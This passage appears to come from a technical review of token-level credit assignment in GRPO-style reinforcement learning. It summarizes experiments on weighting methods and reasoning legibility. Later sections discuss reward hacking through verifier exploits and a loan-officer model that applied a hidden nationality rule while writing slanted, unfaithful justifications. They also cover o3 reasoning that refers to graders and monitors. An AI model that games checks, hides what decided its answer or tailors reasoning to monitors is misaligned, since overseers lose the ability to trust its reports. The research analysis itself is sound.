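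A habit that accompanies success without causing it is a harder case. If the phrase "by symmetry" appears in three right responses and one wrong one, the net push is +2. But $m_i$ measures gradients, which depend on how expected the phrase was, so this count doesn't show that uniform credit teaches the model anything correlated with success. Suppose a model takes a good approach half the time, and passes 80% of the time with it and 20% without it. The model writes "by symmetry" 90% of the time after the good approach and 10% of the time otherwise, and the phrase doesn't affect the result. The phrase then appears in 74% of right responses and 26% of wrong ones.

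Even so, the average push on the words "by symmetry" is zero. After the good approach, the average credit is the same whether or not the model writes them. Writing them is common but has a slope of only +0.1, while omitting them is rare and has a slope of −0.9, so the two cancel. They also cancel after the other approach. The words still become more common because training favors the approach that leads to them, and this would also happen with exact credit. If the good approach rises from 50% to 90% of responses, "by symmetry" rises from 50% to 82%.

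Chance associations within a group remain, as do the effects of unequal weights. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the updates to an opening shared by every response cancel exactly only if all the responses have equal weight. GRPO breaks this condition by averaging over response length. If the right responses are shorter, the net update makes the shared opening more likely, whatever its content.

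This push favors no particular opening, since any other would have received it too, but it can consistently discourage a habit that changes the length of the response. Suppose half the responses are right, right responses have 500 tokens and wrong ones have 1,000, and a routine double-check adds 100 tokens without changing any answer. With credits of +1 and −1, the average credit divided by response length is 0.00050 without the check and 0.00038 with it. Training therefore discourages the check even though length doesn't affect the verifier's score. Cheng and colleagues avoided this bias by dividing by the total length of the group instead. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design Conditions for Intra-Group Learning of Sequence-Level Rewards* that common design choices often prevent cancellation, and that restoring it makes training more stable.

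### Training on successful responses only

If failed responses supply the opposing pushes, training without them should show what uniform credit does without cancellation. Cheng and colleagues ran updates from the same saved model on the same batch, with and without the failures. They sorted tokens by part of speech and measured each group's share of the total increase in log-probability. With successes only, the increase went mostly to template and formatting tokens. With failures included, it shifted toward nouns, verbs and conjunctions, which they interpret as a shift toward reasoning. Part of speech is a crude guide to which tokens are incidental, since an answer can depend on a symbol and not on the nouns around it.

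The comparison also exaggerates how much the model would learn from the success-only update. Dropping the failures amounts to removing the baseline, which adds noise but doesn't change the average update direction for a given prompt. Every token in a successful response then gets a positive push just because the model happened to sample it. Cheng and colleagues measured the changes on the batch they had just trained on, where these pushes are most visible.

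Longer runs suggest that the extra noise can have lasting effects. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained three models for 300 steps on successes only, failures only or both. Training on successes only shortened responses and quickly reduced entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. The models also reused more word sequences from earlier correct responses than when trained on both. One model, Qwen3-8B-Base, stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only final answers. Its reward dropped sharply, then recovered. When trained on failures only, the same model eventually produced garbled text.

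*EAPO* (2026) found the same fall in entropy and length in open-ended question answering. The loss in accuracy can be small. In *Token Hidden Reward* (2025), success-only training lowered average performance by 1.3% compared with GRPO.

The damage seems to be greatest when training reinforces tokens the model already expects. In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that the average information a token carries about the reward cannot exceed its entropy, so predictable tokens can have little exact credit on average. They then trained one version of a model on only the high-entropy tokens in successful responses, and another on only the low-entropy tokens. The low-entropy version needed 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average score on a competition mathematics test. Its entropy collapsed, and it was less likely to solve a problem at least once in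 32 attempts. This is direct evidence that the choice of tokens to reinforce matters under a fixed reward, but it concerns skill and diversity of answers rather than dispositions.

### Do the surviving pushes track exact credit?

Cheng and colleagues also compared the direction in which tokens moved with an estimate of each token's contribution. They resampled completions as *VinePPO* does, 256 from just before each selected token and 256 from just after it. They then divided the difference in average reward by the probability that the model would have chosen a different token, which gives exact credit on a different scale.

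On average, tokens whose probability rose had higher values than tokens whose probability fell, in both right and wrong responses. Uniform credit therefore tended to favor the same tokens that exact credit would, without estimating that credit. The gap was only a few thousandths of a unit of reward, which is unsurprising because most tokens have almost no exact credit. But with a pass rate of 50%, the difference between two averages of 256 completions has a standard error of about 0.04, so the gap is detectable only when averaged over many tokens.

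The gap grew as Cheng and colleagues increased the batch from 16 to 96 prompts and the responses per prompt from one to eight. This would be expected if larger samples cancel more noise. The gap shrank, and sometimes reversed, when nearly all the responses to a prompt received the same reward.

### Keeping opposing responses together

Training software often splits a batch into smaller ones and updates the model after each. Responses to the same prompt can then end up in different updates, so their credits no longer sum to zero within each update. A later update cannot fully restore the balance, because the model has already changed. Cheng and colleagues tried keeping all responses to a prompt in the same update and, separately, waiting until a batch contained enough right and wrong responses. The table gives average percent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

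| Model | Ordinary batches | Prompts kept together | Rewards balanced | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The largest gains came on the 7-billion-parameter model, whose training collapsed with ordinary batches. Putting right and wrong responses into separate updates made performance substantially worse. Keeping prompts together is a cleaner experiment than balancing rewards, which discards some responses and so changes the training data. Keeping prompts together leaves the reward, the data and each response's credit unchanged, so it is direct evidence that the way credits combine affects accuracy.

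Some newer methods sample only one response per prompt and so lose this form of cancellation, as *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) points out. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR*, argue that groups matter partly because they prevent false penalties on tokens in failed responses. When they filtered those tokens, training on single responses gave results comparable to group-based methods on reasoning tasks.

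### How much of the sparing argument remains

The sparing argument assumes that uniform credit pushes incidental tokens up as hard as decisive ones. Both kinds of token do receive the same credit, but the experiments show that this credit is a poor guide to how a token's probability changes. When a mannerism is common to right and wrong responses, the pushes on it mostly cancel within a single update, so finer credit has less reinforcement of incidental tokens to remove than the argument suggests.

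Precise token-level credit has more incidental credit to remove when successes are rare. If one response in eight is right, uniform credit gives it about +2.65 and each wrong response −0.38. A quirk that appears only in the right response gets the full +2.65, with no negative credit from the wrong responses to offset it. Which quirk benefits is mostly chance, but on hard problems this chance has a large effect on each update.

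The optimizer can also undo some of the cancellation. The derivation and the masking test both use plain gradient descent. Cheng and colleagues avoided Adam for the test because its first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each parameter's gradient. A parameter whose gradient contributions nearly cancel can therefore still move by a full step.

The same filter does not protect against a flawed verifier. As in the calculation, uniform credit still reinforces an exploit because the exploit earns reward. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, since they used only mathematics problems with reliable answer checks.

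This evidence about dispositions is indirect. The token measurements cover individual updates, and the longest follow-up repeated updates on one fixed batch, which widened the value gap but introduced no new responses. The experiments did not track a particular mannerism through training or test whether it appeared in unfamiliar tasks. The coupling that Cheng and colleagues identified also occurs mainly between identical tokens. A disposition such as reward-seeking can be worded differently in every response, so any cancellation would have to happen in the deeper layers, which their last-layer analysis leaves out.

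## Giving more or less weight to the tokens that decide the answer

Within a group of responses, much of the undeserved credit and blame cancels out, but chance associations remain. Several research groups have tried to reduce them by keeping the verifier and multiplying the response's credit $A$ by a weight $w_t$ for each token. The weights are never negative, so they change how much credit or blame a token gets, while the verifier still determines which it gets. Comparisons with GRPO are therefore direct evidence about token-level credit, though nearly all of them measure accuracy rather than dispositions.

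### Raising the weight of tokens that move the answer

Li and colleagues would ideally measure how the reward changes when a token changes, but they consider this too expensive. They measure instead how much each token affects the answer the model is about to give. For a finished response, the method works as follows:

1. Find the final answer and record the probabilities that the model assigns to possible tokens there.
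2. Replace one reasoning token with a meaningless padding token, leave the rest of the response as it was, and record the probabilities again.
3. Compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. This is the token's influence, $I_t$.
4. Do the same for every token, then put the values of $\log(1+I_t)$ on a scale from 0 for the least influential token in the response to 1 for the most influential. Call the result $\hat I_t$.
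5. Turn it into a weight:

$$\omega_t=\begin{cases}\hat I_t/\tau & \text{if } \hat I_t<\tau\\[4pt] 1+\beta\,\dfrac{\hat I_t-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } \hat I_t\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

With the paper's settings of $\tau=0.4$ and $\beta=2$, a token at 0.2 on the scale gets half the usual credit, a token at 0.7 gets double, and the most influential token gets triple. A final rescaling keeps the response's total credit fixed.

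Masking every token makes training take 4.2 times as long per token. A faster version adds random noise to the numerical representations of all the tokens at once and estimates each token's influence from a single backward pass, so training takes only 1.4 times as long. On five mathematics benchmarks, the masking version raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 51.3 to 53.7 and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 57.3 to 59.5. The faster version reached 53.2 and 59.2. Weighting tokens by entropy gave 52.5 and 57.9, so measuring influence helped somewhat more than measuring uncertainty.

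The gains depend on moderate weights. Uniform credit scored 75.8 on the benchmark MATH500. The version that needs less compute scored 78.1 with a threshold of 0.3 and 74.2 with a threshold of 0.7, which generally concentrates credit on fewer tokens. Lowering weights without raising any gave 70.1, and only raising them made training unstable and gave 61.3.

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, apply the same idea to whole spans such as "23 + 45 = 68". They mask up to ten spans per response and give more weight to those whose removal makes the answer less probable. On grade-school word problems, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points on three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, although the final difference was statistically significant on only one. Reversing the weights lowered accuracy on all three. Random weights averaging 2.25 also made updates larger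 but did about as well as uniform credit or slightly worse, so larger updates alone do not explain the gain. For 3.5% of the spans, masking made the answer more probable, yet uniform credit reinforces these distracting spans whenever the answer is right.

Pala, Toh and Poria (2026) got mixed results in *GRAIL* when they trained two Qwen3 models with the lower-compute version of Li and colleagues' method. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 57.4, against 55.2 with uniform credit, but the 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.8, against 57.7. Their own method, which also weights tokens by their estimated effect on the answer, reached 58.9 and 62.0 when they applied the weights only to wrong responses. When they applied the weights only to right responses, the scores were 53.3 and 58.2, below uniform credit on the smaller model and barely above it on the larger. This is some evidence against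 the sparing argument, which concerns undeserved credit in right responses. Pala and colleagues also found that their weights peak at the beginning and end of the reasoning regardless of what the words there mean, because later tokens draw heavily on the opening tokens, and the closing tokens are next to the answer.

Influence measured by masking also differs from exact credit, because masking leaves all the later text in place. In the shirt problem, "10" had the largest exact credit, since it raised the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.9. But if the response states "so the price is 30" before giving its final answer, masking "10" may barely affect that answer, because the model can copy the "30". Masking the "30" would affect the answer a lot, even though the model was almost certain to write "30" by then and its exact credit was only 0.1.

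Li and colleagues checked their influence scores against a test closer to exact credit. They replaced a token in a correct response with the model's second choice, had the model regenerate the rest, and recorded whether the answer became wrong. Ranking tokens by influence found more of these decisive tokens than ranking them by entropy. The scores therefore help identify which tokens affect the answer, though they do not estimate exact credit.

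### Judging tokens with the answer in view

Another way to judge tokens is to use a reference solution. In self-distillation, a model writes a response, and a copy with the solution in its prompt assigns its own probabilities to each token. Training then moves the first model's probabilities toward the copy's. *Self-Distilled RLVR* tracked this training for 100 steps. Accuracy peaked within the first 20 steps and then fell, while the model increasingly referred to a solution that was not in its prompt. In one response, it worked out a result and then wrote that "the reference solution says" otherwise.

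The paper attributes this habit to noise. The informed copy's preferences depend on the particular solution in its prompt, which the trained model isn't given. The gradient is harmless when averaged over all the solutions that could have been in that prompt. Each individual gradient also deviates toward one solution, and these deviations can accumulate as training changes the model, even though they average to zero. The filler phrase in the earlier calculation drifted for a similar reason, but here the result was a recognizable habit. This is only indirect evidence about credit, because self-distillation replaces the verifier's reward with a different training target.

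*Self-Distilled RLVR* therefore keeps the verifier's credit and uses the informed copy only to set the weights. If $P(y_t)$ is the ordinary probability of a token and $P^{+}(y_t)$ is its probability with the answer in the prompt, the weight is

$$w_t=\left(\frac{P^{+}(y_t)}{P(y_t)}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)}$$

Tokens that the answer makes more probable get more credit in a right response and less blame in a wrong one. The method limits the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2 and blends them with uniform credit, so a token's credit differs from the uniform value by at most 10% at first and not at all after 50 steps. On five benchmarks that combine images and text, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct averaged 56.2 with these weights, 53.9 with GRPO and 52.5 with self-distillation alone. The model also did better after 200 steps with these weights than after 400 with GRPO.

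The paper argues that this method cannot leak the answer, because the verifier alone decides whether each token gets credit or blame. But the weights can still change the average direction of training. The model writes the filler phrase from the calculation half the time, and the phrase has no effect on passing. Suppose the informed copy writes it 55% of the time. In passing responses, the weight is then 1.1 with the phrase and 0.9 without it, and in failing responses the weights are the reciprocals of these. Before any blending, the phrase's expected update is about 0.025, nearly half of the exploit's 0.054. A phrase like "clearly, the answer must be" might well be more likely when the model can see the answer, and these weights would then teach the model to assert results without deriving them.

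### Lowering the weight of tokens that react to a verdict

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, question whether such probability shifts reliably indicate correctness. They took 400 responses to competition mathematics problems and recomputed each token's probability under two extra prompts. In one, they wrote that a verifier had found the solution correct and praised it extravagantly. In the other, they wrote that the solution was wrong and condemned it. If the shifts reflected correctness, opposite verdicts should have moved the tokens' probabilities in opposite directions.

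Among tokens that shifted noticeably under both prompts, 91% to 96% shifted the same way. Across the full vocabulary, about 58% of the combined training signal from the two prompts fell on the same tokens in the same direction, whereas opposite GRPO credits would produce no such overlap. The overlap rose to 79% with milder prompts and was still 53% when the prompts contained a complete correct or incorrect solution. The largest shifts were mostly on words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", which other words could easily replace, while digits and arithmetic signs barely moved.

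He and colleagues conclude that a large shift mainly shows that a token is sensitive to how the prompt frames the solution. They therefore give such tokens less credit. If $z^{\text{pos}}_t$ and $z^{\text{neg}}_t$ are the changes in a token's log-probability under the two prompts, its sensitivity is $s_t=\max(|z^{\text{pos}}_t|,|z^{\text{neg}}_t|)$, and its weight is

$$w_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_t<\lambda\\[4pt] 1-\gamma\left(1-e^{-\alpha(s_t-\lambda)}\right) & \text{if } s_t\ge\lambda\end{cases}$$

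They set $\lambda=0.05$, $\alpha=10$ and $\gamma=0.2$. A token with a sensitivity of 0.15 then gets a weight of 0.87, and no weight falls below 0.8. Like Li and colleagues, they then rescale to restore the response's total credit. Only about one token in six crosses the threshold, so the rescaling gives the other tokens at most about 4% more credit.

The reported gains are large for such small changes. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 53.7 across five competition benchmarks, compared with 49.0 with GRPO, and Qwen3-4B averaged 73.3, compared with 71.2. He and colleagues also tested the method from *Self-Distilled RLVR*, which averaged slightly below GRPO on the smaller model and about two points below it on the larger.

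The ablations support the paper's diagnosis better than its remedy of lowering the weight of sensitive tokens. One let the direction of large shifts decide whether a token got credit or blame, using a prompt that contained the correct answer. This reversed the sign for at most about 5% of tokens, yet within about 30 updates training collapsed into endless repetition of spans beginning with "The". Another raised the weight of sensitive tokens by up to 20%, which also beat GRPO, but by less than lowering it did. If modest changes in either direction help, part of the gain may have little to do with which tokens are sensitive. A control using random weights of the same size would test this.

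Stronger reductions, with $\gamma$ at 0.5 or 1, made training collapse. He et al. suggest that sensitive tokens carry little problem-specific content but help to hold long reasoning together. Some of these tokens may also have substantial exact credit, since a token like "Wait" can begin a correction that rescues a failing solution. The experiments in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* also suggest this, since training on predictable tokens alone slowed learning considerably.

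Li and colleagues' rule uses influence, the effect of a token on the answer, while He and colleagues' rule uses sensitivity, the effect of a verdict on the token's probability. A digit in a calculation can have high influence and low sensitivity, so both rules may move credit toward it even though they look like opposites. Consistent with this, Khandoga and colleagues found that chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the most influential spans as among the least influential. He and colleagues disagree more sharply with *Self-Distilled RLVR*. Both measure how extra information changes a token's probability, but only *Self-Distilled RLVR* uses the direction of the change to guide credit.

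### Damping improbable tokens in successful responses

Lou and colleagues, who worry that importance weighting can amplify errors, look instead for tokens that are improbable given how certain the model is. If $p_t$ is the probability of the sampled token and $H_t$ is the entropy at that position, their risk score simplifies to

$$r_t=-\log p_t-H_t-\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

A token with a positive score in a successful response gets the weight

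$$w_t=1-\lambda\left(1-e^{-r_t}\right)$$

All other credit stays the same, including all blame in failed responses. At the paper's setting of $\alpha=0.01$, if the model was almost certain of a different token, the score is positive when the token's probability is below 1%. If the model was evenly split among ten options, the threshold falls to 0.1%. With $\lambda=0.9$, a token of probability 0.1% gets a weight of 0.19 when the model was almost certain of a different token, and full credit when it was evenly split.

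The method reduces credit for only about 1.9% of the tokens in successful responses. The average over eight benchmarks and three training runs rose from 28.6 to 31.8 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, from 40.6 to 43.8 on Qwen3-4B-Base, from 44.1 to 46.3 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 44.0 to 46.6 on Olmo-3-1025-7B. When Lou and colleagues trained the two Qwen3 models for twice as long, GRPO's accuracy on a competition test leveled off and then declined, while their method's kept improving.

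The choice of tokens mattered in an ablation on the smallest model, where the full method scored 31.7. Selecting tokens by probability alone gave 29.8, and selecting them by entropy alone gave 28.5. Reducing credit for the same number of randomly chosen tokens gave 27.0, worse than uniform credit. Removing all credit from the risky tokens gave 29.1, so it helped to leave some credit for unusual tokens that turn out to be useful.

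Of these methods, this one comes closest to testing the sparing argument's claim about incidental behavior. Lou and colleagues show a rewarded solution that contains broken formulas, a needless table and stray sentences in Korean, all before a valid derivation. They also had Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, mark local errors in rewarded responses from the first 50 updates of ordinary GRPO training. It marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at the checkpoints they examined, so such errors do receive positive credit. The counts do not show that the errors become more common. They also do not show that the risk score would find them, since an arithmetic slip can be quite probable.

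The method also penalizes harmless tokens that are improbable. Suppose such a token has a weight of 0.19 and no effect on the result, so its exact credit is zero. With the pass rate of 0.46 used earlier, the method gives it a credit of 0.54 × 0.19 in passing responses and the full −0.46 in failing ones, which averages −0.20. The method therefore discourages improbable text in general, which could make reasoning more readable but would also slow the learning of very rare exploits and insights. The exploit in the earlier calculation, which the model chose 10% of the time, would keep all its credit.

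### Whether influence means relevance

A token can influence the answer without being relevant to the task that the developer intended. Li and colleagues derive a limit that makes the difference clear. Let $S$ be the set of answers that a verifier accepts, $P(S)$ the probability that the model gives one of them, and $P_{-t}(S)$ the same probability after masking token $t$. Then

$$\left|P(S)-P_{-t}(S)\right|\le\sqrt{I_t/2}$$

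If a token's influence is 0.02, masking it can change the probability of acceptance by at most 0.1. Low influence is therefore good evidence that a token doesn't affect acceptance when the surrounding text is fixed. But the inequality holds for any set $S$, including the answers that a faulty verifier wrongly accepts, so it doesn't protect against exploits.

Suppose a prompt accidentally contains an answer key. A response copies "30" from the key, adds arithmetic that it doesn't use, and gives 30 as its answer. Masking the copied number changes the answer, while masking the arithmetic does not. If the verifier accepts the answer, influence weighting would give the copying up to three times the usual credit before rescaling and the arithmetic almost none, as the concentration argument predicts. If the key is wrong and the verifier rejects the answer, the same weights would concentrate blame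 on the copying.

A token can also strongly influence the answer without affecting the reward. If the verifier accepts both "0.5" and "1/2", a token that determines the format changes the answer but not the reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a token's influence on the answer can differ from its effect on whether the verifier accepts it.

Relevant work can also have little influence on the answer. Suppose a model checks its result and finds no mistake. Masking the check leaves the answer unchanged, so influence weighting gives the check little credit. Exact credit for starting the check would be positive if such checks sometimes catch errors, because it averages over the ways the check could turn out. Influence weighting could therefore discourage checking that helps on average.

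None of these papers measured reward hacking. Their main training runs used problems with known final answers, and none of the papers deliberately included an exploit. They also didn't test whether people could follow the model's reasoning or whether that reasoning reflected how the model reached its answer. *Self-Distilled RLVR* counted references to an unseen solution, but for self-distillation, not for the weighted version of GRPO.

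Lou and colleagues tested their models furthest from the training tasks. After training on mathematics, they used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond to measure scientific reasoning and found gains of 0.4 to 6.4 points over GRPO. These gains may partly reflect better compliance with instructions, because the scoring required the correct option letter in a specified format. The results are direct evidence that the effects of changing credit can carry over to new subjects, but the tests measured skill rather than what the model is trying to achieve.

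Experiments on code would reveal more, because a program can pass a weak test suite without solving the task. Khandoga and colleagues suspect that code would benefit less from their method, since many parts of a program must be right at once and a program has no single final answer whose probability they could measure. If the method used the probability of passing the tests instead, a line that returns stored answers would rank among the most influential in the program.

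## Reasoning that is reinforced but not used

The weighting methods above are designed to find the tokens that affect a model's answer. On some tasks, though, a trained model could give much the same answer with little of its written reasoning. If the reward depends only on the answer, uniform credit still reinforces that reasoning whenever the answer is right. Finer credit should help legible reasoning most on these tasks.

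### The loan-application experiment

In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to act as a loan officer. Each prompt gave an invented applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses, and asked whether the applicant would repay a $5,000 loan. The model wrote an analysis and then recommended approval or rejection. A hidden rule determined the right recommendation, which in the main run was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The researchers used GRPO with eight responses per prompt. A right recommendation earned up to 2 points, and correct formatting and a valid answer earned up to half a point each. The content of the analysis did not affect the reward.

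The model learned the rule within about 150 updates, and its recommendations then matched the rule for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. It never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly in summaries of the application. Training did change how it described applicants' other details. In one test, two applications from 65-year-old men were identical except for nationality, and both showed expenses $1,090 above income. The model called this a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American.

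Arditi and colleagues repeated the experiment with rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income, and the model learned nearly all of them. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each response used the deciding attribute to justify its recommendation. The share of responses that did so changed much less than the recommendations did. Training tended to make such reasoning more common if, before training, responses that used the attribute were right more often than others, and less common if they were wrong more often.

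One rule about net income is to approve loan applicants with a surplus, and the opposite rule is to reject them. The untrained model usually counts a surplus in the applicant's favor, which gives the right answer under the first rule and the wrong answer under the second. Under the second rule, the model does better when it ignores the surplus or plays it down. After training on that rule, it described surpluses as too small to support a loan and deficits as too small to matter.

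These results are preliminary, according to the write-up. They come from one chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality in a loan decision.

### Vestigial reasoning

In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph (2025) compares such text to organs that have lost their function through evolution. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by chance, and the update reinforces both the approval and whatever reasoning came before it. The model can then learn to write the rule down and follow it, or to apply the rule silently when it computes the recommendation. Both earn full reward. Once the model can apply the rule silently, writing it down doesn't increase the reward, so the model keeps whatever mixture of reasoning it had at that point.

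On this account, the trained model should not need its reasoning. Arditi tested this for Biddulph by forcing the model to begin its response with the recommendation. Agreement with the rule was 73.6% under the original prompt and 81.3% under a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph concluded that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and that agreement had dropped from 99.5% because the format was unfamiliar.

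The drop is larger than it may look, because half the applicants were Canadian and guessing would match the rule 50% of the time. The forced answers kept only 48% and 63% of the trained model's margin over guessing. The unfamiliar format may explain the lost margin, but the model may also have relied partly on its reasoning.

Another of Arditi and colleagues' tests suggests that the model did use its reasoning. They took 1,200 responses that never mentioned nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt, and had the model make a new recommendation from the original reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, even though the rule now required the opposite. When the model could add to the original reasoning, 75% stayed the same. When they deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model continue from there, only about 37% stayed the same.

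Readers of the post disagreed about what this meant. One argued that the model decides from nationality, writes a justification, and then reads its decision back from the justification because that is easier than finding one word in the prompt. This reader expected the model to rely less on the justification after longer or more varied training. Another pointed out that the reasoning often ends with a verdict, such as that the applicant is likely to repay, so the model only has to repeat it in the recommendation. In both accounts, the model takes its answer from the reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't show what determined the decision. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure post-hoc rationalization.

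### What exact credit would teach the loan officer

Exact credit would not have prevented this. Suppose that early in training the model calls a small deficit "minor" half the time and "serious" half the time, whatever the applicant's nationality. It approves 90% of applicants after writing "minor" and 20% after writing "serious". For a Canadian, the chance of a right answer is 0.55 before the word, 0.9 after "minor" and 0.2 after "serious", so "minor" gets a credit of +0.35 and "serious" gets −0.35. For an American, the signs are reversed. Exact credit would therefore teach the model to describe the same deficit differently depending on nationality, because at this stage the description does affect the recommendation.

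Under exact credit, a sentence that honestly stated the rule would also earn positive credit, but only as long as it made the right answer more likely. Once the model gives the right answer without the sentence, the sentence earns nothing.

After training, the exact credit for "minor" is close to zero for Canadians, even if the word has an effect. A token that the model is certain to choose has zero exact credit, however much depends on it, because the expected reward already accounts for the choice. If the model instead wrote "serious" about a Canadian and then followed its own text, "serious" would get a large negative credit, so exact credit can keep slanted reasoning in place.

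Biddulph argues that training reinforces reasoning that correlates with right answers, whether or not it causes them. The earlier "by symmetry" example showed that training does not, on average, directly reinforce a phrase that only accompanies success, although the phrase spreads if training favors the approach that produces it. The pattern Arditi and colleagues found may therefore come largely from reasoning that did influence the recommendation early in training. If so, exact credit would produce a similar pattern. Their experiment did not vary the credit rule, so it is only indirect evidence of what exact credit would do.

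### Measuring whether reasoning matters

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, developed two measures and applied them to a much wider range of tasks. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. For a response with $T$ reasoning tokens, they cut the reasoning off after the first $k$ tokens and record the probability $p_k$ that the model then gives the answer it eventually gave. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after the full reasoning, and average over all the cuts:

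$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(p_k,\,p_T\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For a model that ends up certain of its answer, CIR is about 0.03 bits if the model was already 95% sure at every earlier cut, and about 0.16 bits if it was 50% sure for the first half of the reasoning and certain after that. If CIR is zero for every response, the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the exact credit for every reasoning token is zero and the answer tokens receive all the credit.

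The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests what a reader can learn from the text. Yu and colleagues delete every appearance of the answer from the reasoning, then ask GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise. They acknowledge that this test is lenient. The loan officer's slanted analyses would probably pass, because a reader could infer the recommendation from them without learning the rule.

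Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, including puzzles, matrix manipulation and geometry, with a reward based only on the answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. Tasks that started with high values tended to end with high values (rank correlations were 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR), so training on outcomes preserved good reasoning more reliably than it created it.

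To check whether the model needed its reasoning, they trained a second copy on each task to answer immediately. The copy trained to reason was on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the second copy on tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. This comparison is more informative than forcing immediate answers in the loan experiment, because the second copy had practiced answering without reasoning.

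Reasoning improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. It also improved on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Even there, high scores don't guarantee sound reasoning. In Yu and colleagues' example, the trained model finds the correct area of 4.5 but treats a square region as a triangle and gets the corners wrong.

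They tested two remedies. The first was to train the model on reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, training on 64 examples led to a CIR of about 0.4 and an SR of about 0.65 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 and below 0.1 without examples. Accuracy also improved, even though the examples contained no final answers. This remedy changes the model's starting point but not the reward or the credit rule.

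The second remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward. Raising one measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. A model could also inflate CIR by delaying any sign of its answer until the last few words. Either bonus gives the model a new objective, so the improvement is not evidence that finer credit helps.

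### Strange text: leftover or working language?

The loan officer's reasoning was misleading but fluent. But some reasoning models write passages that people can't follow. In one example, OpenAI's o3 repeats words such as "overshadows" and "illusion" more than ten times. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes, which can operate together.

One explanation is coarse credit. If a model happens to repeat a word after some good reasoning and gets the answer right, the update reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning. 1a3orn calls the result a spandrel, a term from evolutionary biology for a by-product without a function, and compares it to an athlete who keeps wearing the socks from a winning game. Updates to tokens common to right and wrong responses mostly cancel out, so this explanation depends on chance associations with right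 answers, which matter most on hard tasks.

The strange text may instead have a function. It could be a more efficient private language that the model has developed, or meaningless filler that helps the model break out of an unproductive line of thought. 1a3orn suggests deleting the text to tell the explanations apart. Deletion should do little or no harm if the text is a spandrel, some harm if it is useful filler, and a lot of harm if it is a working language.

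The other three causes are deliberate concealment, random drift and conflict between learned habits. Word counts give little support for concealment. The word "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning about science puzzles as in ordinary text, but only 6,943 times as common in its reasoning about alignment tests, where concealment would have been more useful.

According to Meta's report on its Code World Model, which a commenter quotes under 1a3orn's essay, gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training. It sometimes increased later, when gibberish responses happened to succeed and training reinforced them, especially when the model worked on software tasks as an agent. This fits the coarse-credit account well, but it does not rule out that the gibberish helped.

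The researcher Jozdien's report that DeepSeek's R1 often produced gibberish on difficult science questions is also weaker evidence than it first looked. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and none of the reasoning was seriously hard to read. On the questions that had produced the worst text, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. Jozdien accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the original results. Much of the gibberish therefore didn't come from training, and no change in credit would have prevented it.

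The best evidence that some strange text has a function comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026). They examined versions of o3 from successive stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. As training progressed, the model used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and the words increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be grading or monitoring it. Words used this consistently are unlikely to be random. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked what the words meant and didn't test whether the model's answers depended on them, so the words could be meaningful and still have no effect on the reward.

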